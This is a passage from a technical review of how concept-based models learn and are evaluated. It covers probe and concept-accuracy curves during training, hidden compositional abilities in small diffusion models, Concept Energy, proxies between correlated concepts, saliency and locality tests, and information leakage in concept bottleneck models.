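| Never rises | The network doesn't detect the concept; the probe is too restricted or reads the wrong layer; the labels are unreliable | Probe other layers, try a less restricted probe with a control task, and recheck a sample of labels | Wrong layer: experiment (McGrath and colleagues). Others: heuristic |
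| Rises, then falls | The network's preference between the possible answers has shifted; the information has moved to another layer; the learning rate is too high | Plot recall and specificity separately, probe other layers, and check whether other concepts fell at the same time | Shifting preference: experiment (Evanson and colleagues). High learning rate: experiment, but on neuron diversity (Park and colleagues). Moved information: heuristic |
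| Rises only in the training data | The concept predictor or probe has memorised examples; the held-out examples come from a different source | Score new examples from the same source as the training data | Heuristic |
| Rises with a correlated concept | The network uses one concept as a proxy for the other; it has learned both; a change in the training settings improved both | Score the examples in which only one of the two is present | Proxy: experiment (Evanson and colleagues). Training settings: seen in one run (Schmalwasser and colleagues). Learned both: heuristic |
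| Stays flat while task accuracy rises | The task doesn't need the concept; the network has found a shortcut; in a jointly trained bottleneck model, $\lambda$ is too low | Test the task where the suspected shortcut fails, or train briefly with a higher $\lambda$ | Low $\lambda$: experiment, but on finished models (Koh and colleagues). Others: heuristic |

When a network's accuracy on two concepts rises together during training, examples that show only one of the concepts can be more useful than the rest of the test set for checking whether the network has learned both. Suppose that, of 1,000 bird photographs, 450 show both a striped wing and a hooked beak, 450 show neither, and 100 show only one of them. A network that detects only hooked beaks, and answers "striped wing" whenever it finds one, will score 90% on striped wings overall but zero on the 100 photographs that show only one feature.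 A network that detects both features will do well on those photographs too.

When accuracy on a concept rises on the training data but not on the held-out set, testing the network on new examples from the same source as the training data helps show why. If it does badly on them too, it has probably memorised its training examples, and the builder can try more data or stronger limits on the weights. If it does well, the held-out set probably differs from the training data, perhaps because the photographs came from another camera or the annotators used another standard, and stopping training earlier is unlikely to help much.

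Once these checks point to a cause, the builder can test it by returning to the last good checkpoint and continuing the run twice, once as before and once with a single change, such as a lower learning rate. If the concept's accuracy falls again only in the unchanged run, and the same thing happens with different random seeds, the change probably fixed the fault. None of the studies above used per-concept curves this way, so it is still a working assumption that watching them leads to better training runs.

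## Does a rising curve show when a concept was learned?

A concept curve shows when one particular test starts to succeed, which may not be when the network learned the concept. Suppose the accuracy of a probe for "striped wing" rises from 55% to 90% between steps 2,000 and 4,000. This shows that a linear classifier became able to read the concept from one layer during that interval. The network may have had the information earlier in a form that the probe couldn't read, and it may start using the information much later or never. Some concepts are readable before any learning, like the piece counts that probes could recover from AlphaZero's raw board input.

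Scoring a network's outputs instead of its activations doesn't establish when it learned a concept either, because the network may be able to use the concept before ordinary inputs prompt it to.

### An ability that ordinary prompts missed

The clearest example is a small diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained the model on 32-pixel-wide images, each showing a single circle. The prompts specified colour and size with numbers instead of words. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. It had no small blue circles, so the model could draw one only by combining a colour and a size it had seen separately.

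A second network, which had made no errors on its own held-out images, classified the colour and size of each generated picture. The curves therefore show how accurately the model generates each concept, not how accurately it detects the concept in an input.

Park and colleagues found that the speed of learning depended on what they call concept signal. If $z$ is the list of concept values and $\mathcal{G}$ is the process that turns them into an image, the signal of concept $i$ is

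$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|,$$

or how much the image changes when that concept changes slightly. They strengthened the colour signal by moving red and blue further apart, and the size signal by making the large circles larger relative to the small ones. They defined speed as one divided by the number of training steps needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen combination. For both concepts, a stronger signal meant faster learning. This makes sense because the training loss compares pixels, so a concept that changes the pixels more has a larger effect on the loss.

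A curve that rises late may therefore mean only that the concept is visually subtle. If the same holds for bird photographs, the curve for a thin ring around the eye would rise later than the curve for belly colour, even if both matter equally for identifying the species.

Early in training, when asked for a small blue circle, the model drew something close to one of the training classes. It got the concept with the stronger signal right and the other wrong, drawing small red circles if size had the stronger signal and large blue ones if colour did. Park and colleagues plotted colour accuracy against size accuracy for each run. The curve moved towards the class the model was copying, then turned suddenly towards the correct combination. The turn came later when one signal was much stronger than the other.

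They reproduced these paths with a simple model in which accuracy follows a moving target:

$$d(t) = \tilde{z} + \frac{\hat{z} - \tilde{z}}{1 + e^{-(t - \tilde{t})}}.$$

The target moves from the copied class $\tilde{z}$ to the correct one $\hat{z}$ and is halfway there at time $\tilde{t}$. The equation describes the turn well, but it doesn't explain why the turn happens, because it assumes that the target switches.

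Park and colleagues then asked whether the model could already draw small blue circles at the turn. They tested saved checkpoints in three ways:

- They gave the ordinary prompt for a small blue circle.
- They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by replacing the usual muted blue of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) with (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue.
- They changed the model's internal encoding of the prompt, $h$, to $h + \alpha h_{\text{blue}} - \beta h_{\text{large}}$. This adds some of the direction for "blue" and removes some of the direction for "large", with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting the amounts.

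With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, close to the sudden turn. Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would have dated the ability about 2,000 steps too late in some runs and missed it in the others.

The comparison slightly favours the exaggerated prompts, because Park and colleagues tried five colour settings at each checkpoint and reported the best. They also tried several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But none of these settings worked much before 6,000 steps, so the extra attempts can't be the whole explanation. It is more debatable whether a model that needs an exaggerated blue can already draw a small blue circle, or has only part of the ability.

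In another test, Park and colleagues took the component that encodes the prompt from the final checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. In some runs, the modified checkpoints could draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting at about the point in training when the other two methods began to work. In those runs, the part of the model that draws was apparently ready before the part that interprets the prompt. In other runs, the swap didn't help.

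### Hats, smiles and missing colour words

The gap was larger on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Park and colleagues trained the diffusion model on men with and without hats and on women without hats, then asked it for women with hats. After two million steps, ordinary prompts still mostly produced women without hats. Changing the model's internal activations did produce women with hats, and accuracy with this method rose at about 500,000 steps. Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model never learned to combine the two concepts.

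A second CelebA experiment held out images of smiling women, and its result is less clear. The main text of *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* says the model learned to generate them, but an appendix says it had not fully learned to after two million steps. Both describe an early copying phase followed by a turn.

Prompts in real datasets often leave concepts out. A caption may say "strawberry" without "red" because most strawberries are red. Park and colleagues show an image generator drawing a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one. To study this, they trained their small model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. They then prompted it for a blue triangle, with no words hidden.

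The more often the word "red" was hidden from the triangle prompts, the more steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy. The triangles it eventually drew also changed from blue to purple to red as the share of hidden words increased. If no prompt for a triangle mentions red, nothing in the prompts teaches the model to separate redness from being a triangle.

The paper's equation for this effect moves the model's target for colour from 1 (blue) to $1 - s\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the percentage of prompts with the word hidden and $s$ is 0.01. The target is 0.5, midway between red and blue, when half the prompts have the word hidden, and 0 (red) when all of them do.

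With half the words hidden, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000. So a flat curve here has at least two possible explanations. The model may have tied the colour to the shape, or it may be able to separate them but not when given an ordinary prompt.

### Looking for the concept in the training loss

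Wang and colleagues investigated when the training loss depends on a concept, and whether that happens before a probe can read it. They studied two models from Pythia, a public family of language models, with about 410 million and one billion weights. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The gradient of this loss with respect to a layer's activations shows which changes to them would affect the prediction most. If an unusually large share of the gradient lies in the directions that a part-of-speech probe uses, the loss is sensitive to changes in those directions.

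They call their measure Concept Energy and compute it for each concept, layer and checkpoint.

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept, and take the $k$ independent directions that it uses, written as the columns of a matrix $U$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss at up to eight positions in each of 1,000 passages of text.
3. Find the share of the squared gradient that lies in the probe's directions. Call this share $\pi$.
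4. Divide $\pi$ by $k/d$, the average share for $k$ random directions in a layer with $d$ activations, and take the logarithm.
5. Do the same with a probe trained on a control task, and subtract the result.

In symbols,

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{Concept Energy} = \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d} - \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d}.$$

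For example, the part-of-speech probe uses 15 directions, and each layer of the smaller model has 1,024 activations, so 15 random directions would hold about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions hold 3% and the control's hold 1.5%, Concept Energy is 1. It rises by 1 each time the real probe's share doubles relative to the control's.

The 12 concepts included part of speech, types of named entity, and how often words and word sequences occur. For each concept, Wang and colleagues compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when the probe's selectivity rose most steeply, averaging each time over layers. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. These counts depend heavily on which point of the Concept Energy curve is used, as the table shows. In the table, "same time" means that the two points were less than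 half the usual gap between checkpoints apart.

| Point on the Concept Energy curve | Smaller model: before the probe's steepest rise, same time, after | Larger model: before, same time, after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest value | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Half of the total area above zero | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

The first peak was a reasonable choice because the hypothesis was about when the loss first becomes sensitive to a concept. However, about 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some kept rising after the probe's score had levelled off. The results therefore support an early link between the loss and many concepts, but they don't show that most of the link comes before the probe's steepest rise.

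For one concept, singular versus plural, Wang and colleagues also tested the smaller model's output by measuring how often it preferred a sentence whose verb agreed with its subject to one whose verb didn't. The probe for this concept improved fastest at around step 297, and the first Concept Energy peak came at around step 357, too close to tell which came first. The model's output improved fastest at around step 1,414, much later than the probe. Some of this delay could be because the probe and the output test used different sentences.

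A level accuracy curve also doesn't show that a concept has kept the same role in the network's predictions. The smaller model's predictions most closely matched plain word frequencies at step 256, and the larger model's at step 128. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies, presumably because the models made more use of context, but probes could still read word frequency just as well.

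Concept Energy doesn't show that role either. It measures how the loss gradient lines up with the probe's directions, so Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that a model uses a concept. They also note that those directions may carry other properties that go with the concept.

### When the probe is already at its ceiling

A curve can't order checkpoints if the score is already nearly perfect at the first one. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found this problem in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The concepts were elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. For each element, a linear probe had to distinguish the token used as that element from the same token elsewhere, such as the word "for" in a comment.

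The median accuracy over 164 concepts was 65.3% on an untrained copy of the model and already 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps and 4.19 billion tokens. It was 99.9% at both later checkpoints tested, the last after about two trillion tokens. At each trained checkpoint, at least 145 concepts scored 99% or more. The area under the ROC curve was also at its ceiling.

Wilam proposes reading the network's individual neurons instead. The method compares a set of prompts $A$, in which the Python element has its proper role, with a set $B$, in which the same token appears outside that role. For each neuron $j$, the calibrated concept profile is

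$$p_j = \operatorname{mean}_A\!\left(\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_B\!\left(\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the neuron's activation, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds more strongly to the element's role than to the token alone, by twice its ordinary spread. Wilam generates prompts with names, lengths and surrounding code drawn at the rates found in a large collection of Python files. A second draw of prompts shows how much the profile changes by chance, and the size of that change serves as the unit of noise.

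The profiles kept changing after the probes had reached their ceiling. The median change was 8.56 noise units between the first two trained checkpoints and 3.56 between the last two of the first 20 checkpoints, with each pair 1,000 steps apart. But a changing profile doesn't necessarily mean better detection, since a network can shift the same information from one set of neurons to another.

To test whether the neurons mattered, Wilam zeroed the activations of the 5% of neurons with the largest profile values and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar allows only one next token. The last row of the table gives the median increase in loss for 16 concepts, after subtracting the increase from zeroing the same number of random neurons. The probe's margin is how far held-out prompts are from its decision boundary.

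| Measure | Untrained | 4.19 billion tokens | 83.9 billion | 2,034 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probe accuracy | 65.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Median probe margin | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| Size of the response to `for` | 15.7 | 184.5 | 143.0 | 96.0 |
| Extra loss from removing the neurons | – | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

An extra loss of 0.40 means the model gives the correct token roughly a third less probability. Removing the neurons did much more damage late in training, although the probes had been almost perfect since the first trained checkpoint. But the estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.02 to 0.14 at the first checkpoint and 0.10 to 0.70 at the last. The chosen neurons also tend to respond to many Python elements, so removing them may do general damage that removing random neurons does not.

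The new measures also point to different times. The response to `for` was largest at the first trained checkpoint and then fell by almost half, while the extra loss kept growing. A practitioner trying to tell from a profile when a concept was learned would still have to decide which of these changes counts.

The method is also limited to concepts that someone has named, and the profile depends on the mix of prompts. Changing the proportions of names, lengths and other logged features in the prompts shifted a typical profile by 2.34 noise units, more than twice as much as drawing new prompts did. For eight elements, including `for` and `if`, the sets $A$ and $B$ also differed in the surrounding code. Wilam tested one model on short pieces of one programming language. Recording all the checkpoints took about two terabytes of storage, though the probes take far fewer resources to run.

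### Better ways to date a concept

One way to address the ceiling problem is to use a harder test. Wilam tried this by using probes to distinguish two grammatical roles of the same token, such as `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension (a compact way of building a list). The median accuracy was again 99.9% from the first trained checkpoint. But other tests leave more room for accuracy to rise. When Wang and colleagues trained probes to choose among 16 parts of speech, the median accuracy over all checkpoints was about 82% in the three layers they examined most closely.

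Earlier checkpoints would help more. Wilam fitted probes at only three trained checkpoints, the first at step 1,000, and the whole rise happened before then. Wang and colleagues had 11 of their 19 checkpoints by that step. The OpenCoder results therefore don't show that probes can't follow a concept through training. Probes may date a concept's first appearance well but be of little use after that.

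Selectivity corrects for what a probe can memorise, but it doesn't solve the ceiling problem. If the real score is stuck at 99.9% and the control score hardly changes, their difference hardly changes either. Using selectivity also makes little difference to the dates. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary probe scores, the first Concept Energy peak came before the steepest rise for 10 concepts in each model, compared with 11 and nine when they used selectivity.

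Causal tests, which change or remove something inside the network, come closest to showing when the network becomes able to use a concept. They are better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. If adding a "blue" direction produces a small blue circle at step 6,000, the model had at least part of that ability by then. If it fails at step 5,000, the ability may be missing, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong direction or strength. Removing neurons has the opposite weakness, since the output may get worse only because the removal damaged something else.

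All three studies used small models, and the work on Concept Energy and calibrated profiles comes from recent preprints. The sizes of the gaps, such as the 2,000 steps for the blue circles, will probably differ in other networks. The difference between a concept that a probe can read and one that the network uses is likely to matter in other networks too, because a probe is never part of the network it reads.

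With a concept bottleneck model, a practitioner can, with little extra work, measure both how accurately the model detects striped wings and how much its label predictor responds to that concept. The usual accuracy score measures detection at each checkpoint. To measure the response, the practitioner switches the "striped wing" value between absent and present and counts how many outputs change. If accuracy levels off at step 4,000 but the outputs don't start to change until step 9,000, reporting only that the model learned the concept by step 4,000 would be misleading.

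## Does an accurate concept rest on the right evidence?

A model can identify "striped wing" correctly in every held-out photograph and still not work as a practitioner expects. Its concept predictor may rely on a proxy, such as a long beak, that goes with striped wings in the data. Or it may detect the stripes but give the label predictor a value that also contains information about other things, which is called leakage. Held-out accuracy can't reveal either fault, and a model can have one without the other.

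### When two concepts go together

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher measured the correlation between concepts' labels in two datasets. The correlation is 1 if two concepts have the same labels in every image, 0 if their labels are unrelated, and negative if one concept tends to be absent when the other is present. In the CUB bird photographs, a blue forehead nearly always comes with a blue crown, and yellow underparts with a yellow belly. GTSRB has 50,000 images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and only the stop sign has an octagonal shape or the word "stop". A model that detects only octagons would therefore score perfectly on the word "stop", because the labels don't distinguish the two concepts.

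Heidemann and colleagues took pairs of CUB concepts that sometimes appear apart and compared balanced accuracy on images showing exactly one of the two with balanced accuracy on images showing both or neither. The stronger the positive correlation between two concepts, the lower the accuracy on images with only one of them. For negatively correlated pairs, accuracy was lower on images with both or neither, which are unusual for those pairs. Models that use one concept to predict the other would be expected to show this pattern.

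The comparison needs examples of each kind, and these may not exist. On GTSRB, only 18 of the 903 pairs of concepts had enough examples. On CUB, the results cover 5,095 of the 6,216 possible pairs, presumably for the same reason. The CUB test also fails to detect when a model recognises the species and recalls its labels, because such a model will do well even on birds with only one of the two concepts.

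A pairwise comparison can also point to the wrong proxy. For the traffic-sign concepts "number 1" and "number 2", which had a correlation of 0.64, accuracy on "number 2" was lower when only one number was present, while accuracy on "number 1" hardly changed. This suggests that the models had learned "number 1" and were using it to predict "number 2". But when Heidemann and colleagues edited the 1 out of an image, neither prediction changed much, while editing out the 2 changed both. In some of the five models, neither number seemed to matter. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the models used other features that the pairwise correlations don't capture.

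### Testing on data without the correlation

The clearest way to expose a proxy is to test the model on data in which the concepts are uncorrelated. Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of two to four solid shapes, controlling how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of triangles) appeared together in training. On an uncorrelated test set, accuracy on the torus stayed high at every level of training correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations with less training data.

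One of these models was trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89. Its ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test images had the same correlation as the training images. Comparing images that had only one of the shapes with images that had both or neither did reveal it, as did removing the icosphere and checking whether the model's answer changed.

They then trained models on every pair of shapes with a correlation of 1. The table shows accuracy on uncorrelated test images for four of the pairs.

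| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy on each | Lowest accuracy on another shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% and 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% and 99.8% | Cylinder, 80.7% |
| Cylinder and torus | 46.9% and 99.3% | Cube, 74.6% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% and 78.4% | Cylinder, 97.6% |

In the first three rows, the model learned one shape well and apparently used it to predict the other. With cubes and spheres, it partially learned both. The last column shows that a correlation can also harm concepts outside the pair, probably because similar shapes share features inside the network. When the model can do without learning cubes, it may not learn the features that would have helped it with cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape reduced this side effect.

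Giving more weight in training to images with only one of the correlated shapes also helped. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% on the icosphere and from 75.6% to 83.2% on the cube. It can't help at a correlation of 1, because no such images exist.

A test set with uncorrelated concepts is easy to generate for coloured solids but hard to assemble for photographs or x-rays. It also removes only the correlations that its builder thought of. If birds with striped wings tend to have long beaks and appear near ponds, a test set that separates only wings from beaks will not reveal that a model is detecting ponds instead of striped wings.

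### Where in the image the evidence is

Another approach is to check which part of the image affects a concept's value. The usual tool is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to an output. One method, Integrated Gradients, changes a meaningless baseline image into the real one in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made saliency maps for concepts in CUB models, using photographs in which the models had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", none of the three kinds of map they tried highlighted the leg.

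An earlier paper by Furby's team, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), found that different concepts often had similar maps. In one model, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head were similar. Someone who looked at only one of these maps might take it as evidence that the model was using the right part of the bird.

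The species-wide CUB labels partly explain these results. When a photograph shows only the head, a model has to use other parts of the image to get the tail label right, so training rewards it for ignoring where the tail is.

Furby and colleagues used their pictures of three playing cards to test whether better labels lead to better evidence. They trained bottleneck models on three versions of the dataset, which differed in which cards appeared together. In every version, a card had the label "present" only if it was visible. To see which pixels supported each concept, they used a method that works backwards from the concept's value and divides it among the pixels. They then measured what share of the positive relevance (the evidence for "present") on the three cards fell on the right card. Spreading it evenly would give about a third.

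| Cards in the pictures | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of the 52 cards | 99.932% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Many different poker hands, with each type equally common | 99.914% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Six fixed hands, using 11 cards | 99.99% | Low for most cards |

The models with the highest concept accuracy used the worst evidence. In the six fixed hands, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so a model could predict both by detecting either one. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two hands, and for these cards the relevance did fall mostly on the right card.

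The results on real chest x-rays were less clear. With ordinary labels for each image, the saliency maps differed between findings and often overlapped with the areas that radiologists had outlined, but at most about 40% of a concept's positive relevance fell within the outlines. When Furby and colleagues restricted the data so that the same findings always appeared together, the maps for all the findings looked alike. Concept accuracy also fell, from 75% to between 58% and 64%, so here the drop in accuracy was some sign of the problem.

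### What saliency maps can prove

A saliency map shows which part of one image influenced one output of one model, but it doesn't identify the feature the model used there. If a map for "striped wing" highlights the wing, the model may be detecting stripes or a dark colour that striped wings happen to have. A correct location therefore can't prove that the model has learned the concept.

A saliency map that highlights the wrong location doesn't prove that the model is at fault either. Margeloiu and colleagues say that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models, and Heidemann and colleagues advise using saliency maps only alongside other tests. The three kinds of map that missed the bird's leg all use gradients, so they may share the same weaknesses.

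Comparisons between models are more convincing. The playing-card experiment used the same saliency method and network design for all three datasets, so a weakness in the method can't easily explain why the maps were accurate for two of them and not the third. A score for a single concept can still mislead. With six fixed hands, the five of clubs had a high share of relevance on the right card, but only because the model also used that card to predict the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts.

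### Changing the image

A more direct test is to change part of the image and see whether the concept's value changes. When Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a bird photograph, their models still confidently predicted three concepts that describe the bill. Two of these predictions stayed confident even with the whole head removed.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into three scores. The paper defines a concept's local region, $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$, as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine concept $j$. For "red fruit", that might be the pixels of the fruit but not the background. A model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect its prediction of the concept.

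- The strictest score searches for the change outside the region that has the greatest effect on the prediction. For one image, it is
$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'}\,\big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|,$$
where $x'$ must match $x$ inside $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ but can differ anywhere else.
- A second score uses only real examples. It finds the example with the same label for concept $j$ whose predicted value differs most from that of $x$.
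- The masking scores cover part of the image with a constant value. Covering the concept's own region should change the prediction, and covering the region of an unrelated concept should not.

Raman and colleagues report that many commonly used concept models fail to respect locality, and that this can happen even when the data contain no shortcut.

Each score has a weakness. The strictest one may find a pattern that no camera would record, so a bad result shows that irrelevant pixels can change the prediction but not that they usually do. The score that uses real examples compares two images that may differ inside the local region. If one bird has bold stripes and the other has faint ones, it is reasonable for their predicted values to differ. Masking avoids both problems, but someone has to mark where each concept is, and a grey rectangle over a wing is unlike anything in the training photographs.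 If the prediction changes, the rectangle itself may have caused the change. None of these tests works for a concept that depends on the whole image, such as a bird's overall shape.

Birders often infer the colour of a hidden tail from the species, and they are usually right. A model that relies on a similar proxy may be good enough if the proxy is reliable, the model will only see birds from the same population, and nobody will inspect its concepts. Raman and colleagues object that such a model is less robust to changes in irrelevant features, and that its concepts no longer explain its outputs. If the model reports "striped tail" because it has recognised the species, citing the tail as the reason for naming that species is circular.

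### Information in the decimals

Leakage can occur even when the concept predictor uses the right part of the image. Suppose two species have black wings and share every other listed concept. The model gives "black wing" a value of 0.91 for every photograph of the first species and 0.97 for every photograph of the second. Both values are above 0.5, so concept accuracy for "black wing" is 100%. A label predictor that received only the true concept labels could do no better than guess between the two species, because their labels are identical. But a label predictor that receives the decimal values can learn to distinguish them without error by choosing the second species whenever the value is above 0.94.

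A person who inspects this model will find the same explanation for both species, that the wing is black. If that person corrects 0.91 to the true value of 1, the model will change a right answer to a wrong one. The area under the ROC curve doesn't help detect this problem, because it stays at a perfect 1 as long as birds without black wings get lower values than both species.

In joint training, the task loss rewards the model for learning decimals like these. Margeloiu and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by jointly training knee x-ray models with only one concept each. Predicting severity from that concept's true grade gave errors (RMSE) of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single grade doesn't contain that much information about severity, so the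 concept values must have contained information beyond the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that training the concept predictor separately would remove the training pressure toward leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage still occurs. They made a synthetic dataset with two input features, three concepts of which exactly one is present in each example, and a yes-or-no task. They used sequential training, so the task labels had no effect on the concept predictor.

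| What the label predictor receives | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, as values between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, as unrestricted values | 95.9% |
| The two input features, without concepts | 99.3% |

The predicted concepts were much more useful for the task than the true ones. The concept predictor with unrestricted values was right only 87.0% of the time, so this isn't an example of leakage with perfect concept accuracy. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then used the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were always absent, so their true values contained no information about the task, which was to tell odd digits from even ones. A label predictor trained on the two predicted values was still right for 69% of the digits, compared with 50% for guessing.

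### Why training the concepts separately isn't enough

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a geometric explanation. Their examples are points in four clusters on a plane. The concept is present in the upper two clusters and absent in the lower two. Each half contains one cluster from each class, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the class. The concept predictor can tell whether the concept is present from a point's height alone. The last column shows the value it would output if it converted the height directly into a probability.

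| Centre of cluster | Concept | Class | Concept value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | Absent | A | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | Absent | B | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | Present | A | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | Present | B | 0.88 |

The concept values are on the right side of 0.5 in every row, but they also identify the cluster and therefore the class. Nobody trained the concept predictor to do this, but it happens because a concept's value reflects how far an example is from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and different classes can lie at different distances. In tests on data like this, a label predictor was right 85.6% of the time with the unrounded values and 49.5% with the values rounded to yes or no.

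More concepts can carry more of this extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and labelling each digit by the side it fell on. Classifying digits as odd or even from one such concept was 59.2% accurate using its predicted value and 55.8% accurate using its true label. With 100 concepts, the figures were 92.4% and 78.3%. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if flat boundaries can separate the classes in a $d$-dimensional space, they can very probably still do so using only the values of random concepts, once the number of concepts is roughly proportional to $d$. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a long list of concepts is relevant to the task.

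### Measuring leakage

Mutual information gives leakage a precise definition. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the task label $Y$ is, and the mutual information $I(C_i; Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the true value of concept $i$ is known. Task leakage occurs if the predicted value $\hat{C}_i$ gives more information about the task than the true value does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

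*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage isn't always undesirable. Under its definition, inter-concept leakage occurs if two predicted concepts give more information about each other than the true concepts do.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these definitions into two scores. Let $s(Z) = I(Z; Y)/H(Y)$ be the share of the uncertainty about the task that disappears once $Z$ is known. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is how much larger this share is for the predicted concept than for the true one:

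$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\; s(\hat{C}_i) - s(C_i)\big).$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. It uses $r(A, B) = I(A; B)/\sqrt{H(A)H(B)}$, the information that two concepts share, scaled by their entropies:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat{C}_i, \hat{C}_j) - r(C_i, C_j)\big).$$

Both range from 0 to 1. In the black-wing example, if the two species are equally common, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The true concept is always "present", so it gives no information about the species, while the predicted value identifies the species. The CTL for "black wing" is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$, the maximum, even though concept accuracy is perfect.

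Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of jointly trained models that had nearly the same concept and task accuracy but different amounts of leakage. The last column, calculated from the drop they report, shows task accuracy after replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones. As before, $\lambda$ is the weight on the concept loss.

| Data | Concept values and $\lambda$ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | After correcting every concept |
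|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a table | Probabilities, 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Numbers in a table | Logits, 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 70% |
| Flat shapes | Logits, 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Flat shapes | Logits, 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 86% |
| Solid shapes | Probabilities, 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Solid shapes | Probabilities, 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The last two models have the same scores on every ordinary accuracy measure, but one gets two-thirds of its answers wrong when given the correct concepts. The leakage scores correctly identified the leakier model in each pair. This is strong evidence against using concept accuracy alone to decide whether interventions will work, although all three datasets are synthetic.

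Across larger sets of models, including some for CUB and skin lesions, correcting the concepts tended to do more damage in models with higher CTL. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all eight comparisons. For ICL, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five.

Parisini and colleagues say that both scores systematically outperform an older one, the Oracle Impurity Score, which is calculated by training small networks to predict each concept from the value of every other. Their results support this for CTL, but ICL had a lower correlation than the older score in three of the eight comparisons. The older score was also well above zero for models that pass on only rounded concepts and so can't leak in this way. Furby and colleagues used it on their playing-card models and got 0.21 for random cards, 0.19 for varied poker hands and 0.26 for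 six fixed hands. The higher figure for fixed hands may well reflect extra leakage, but the other two don't show that those models leaked.

Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but never to zero, and when $\lambda$ was very high, the models sometimes failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Logits leaked more than probabilities. A label predictor that was too simple for the task also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, apparently because part of the calculation moved into the concept values. Choosing a linear label predictor because it is easy to understand may therefore make the concepts harder to understand.

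### What the leakage scores miss

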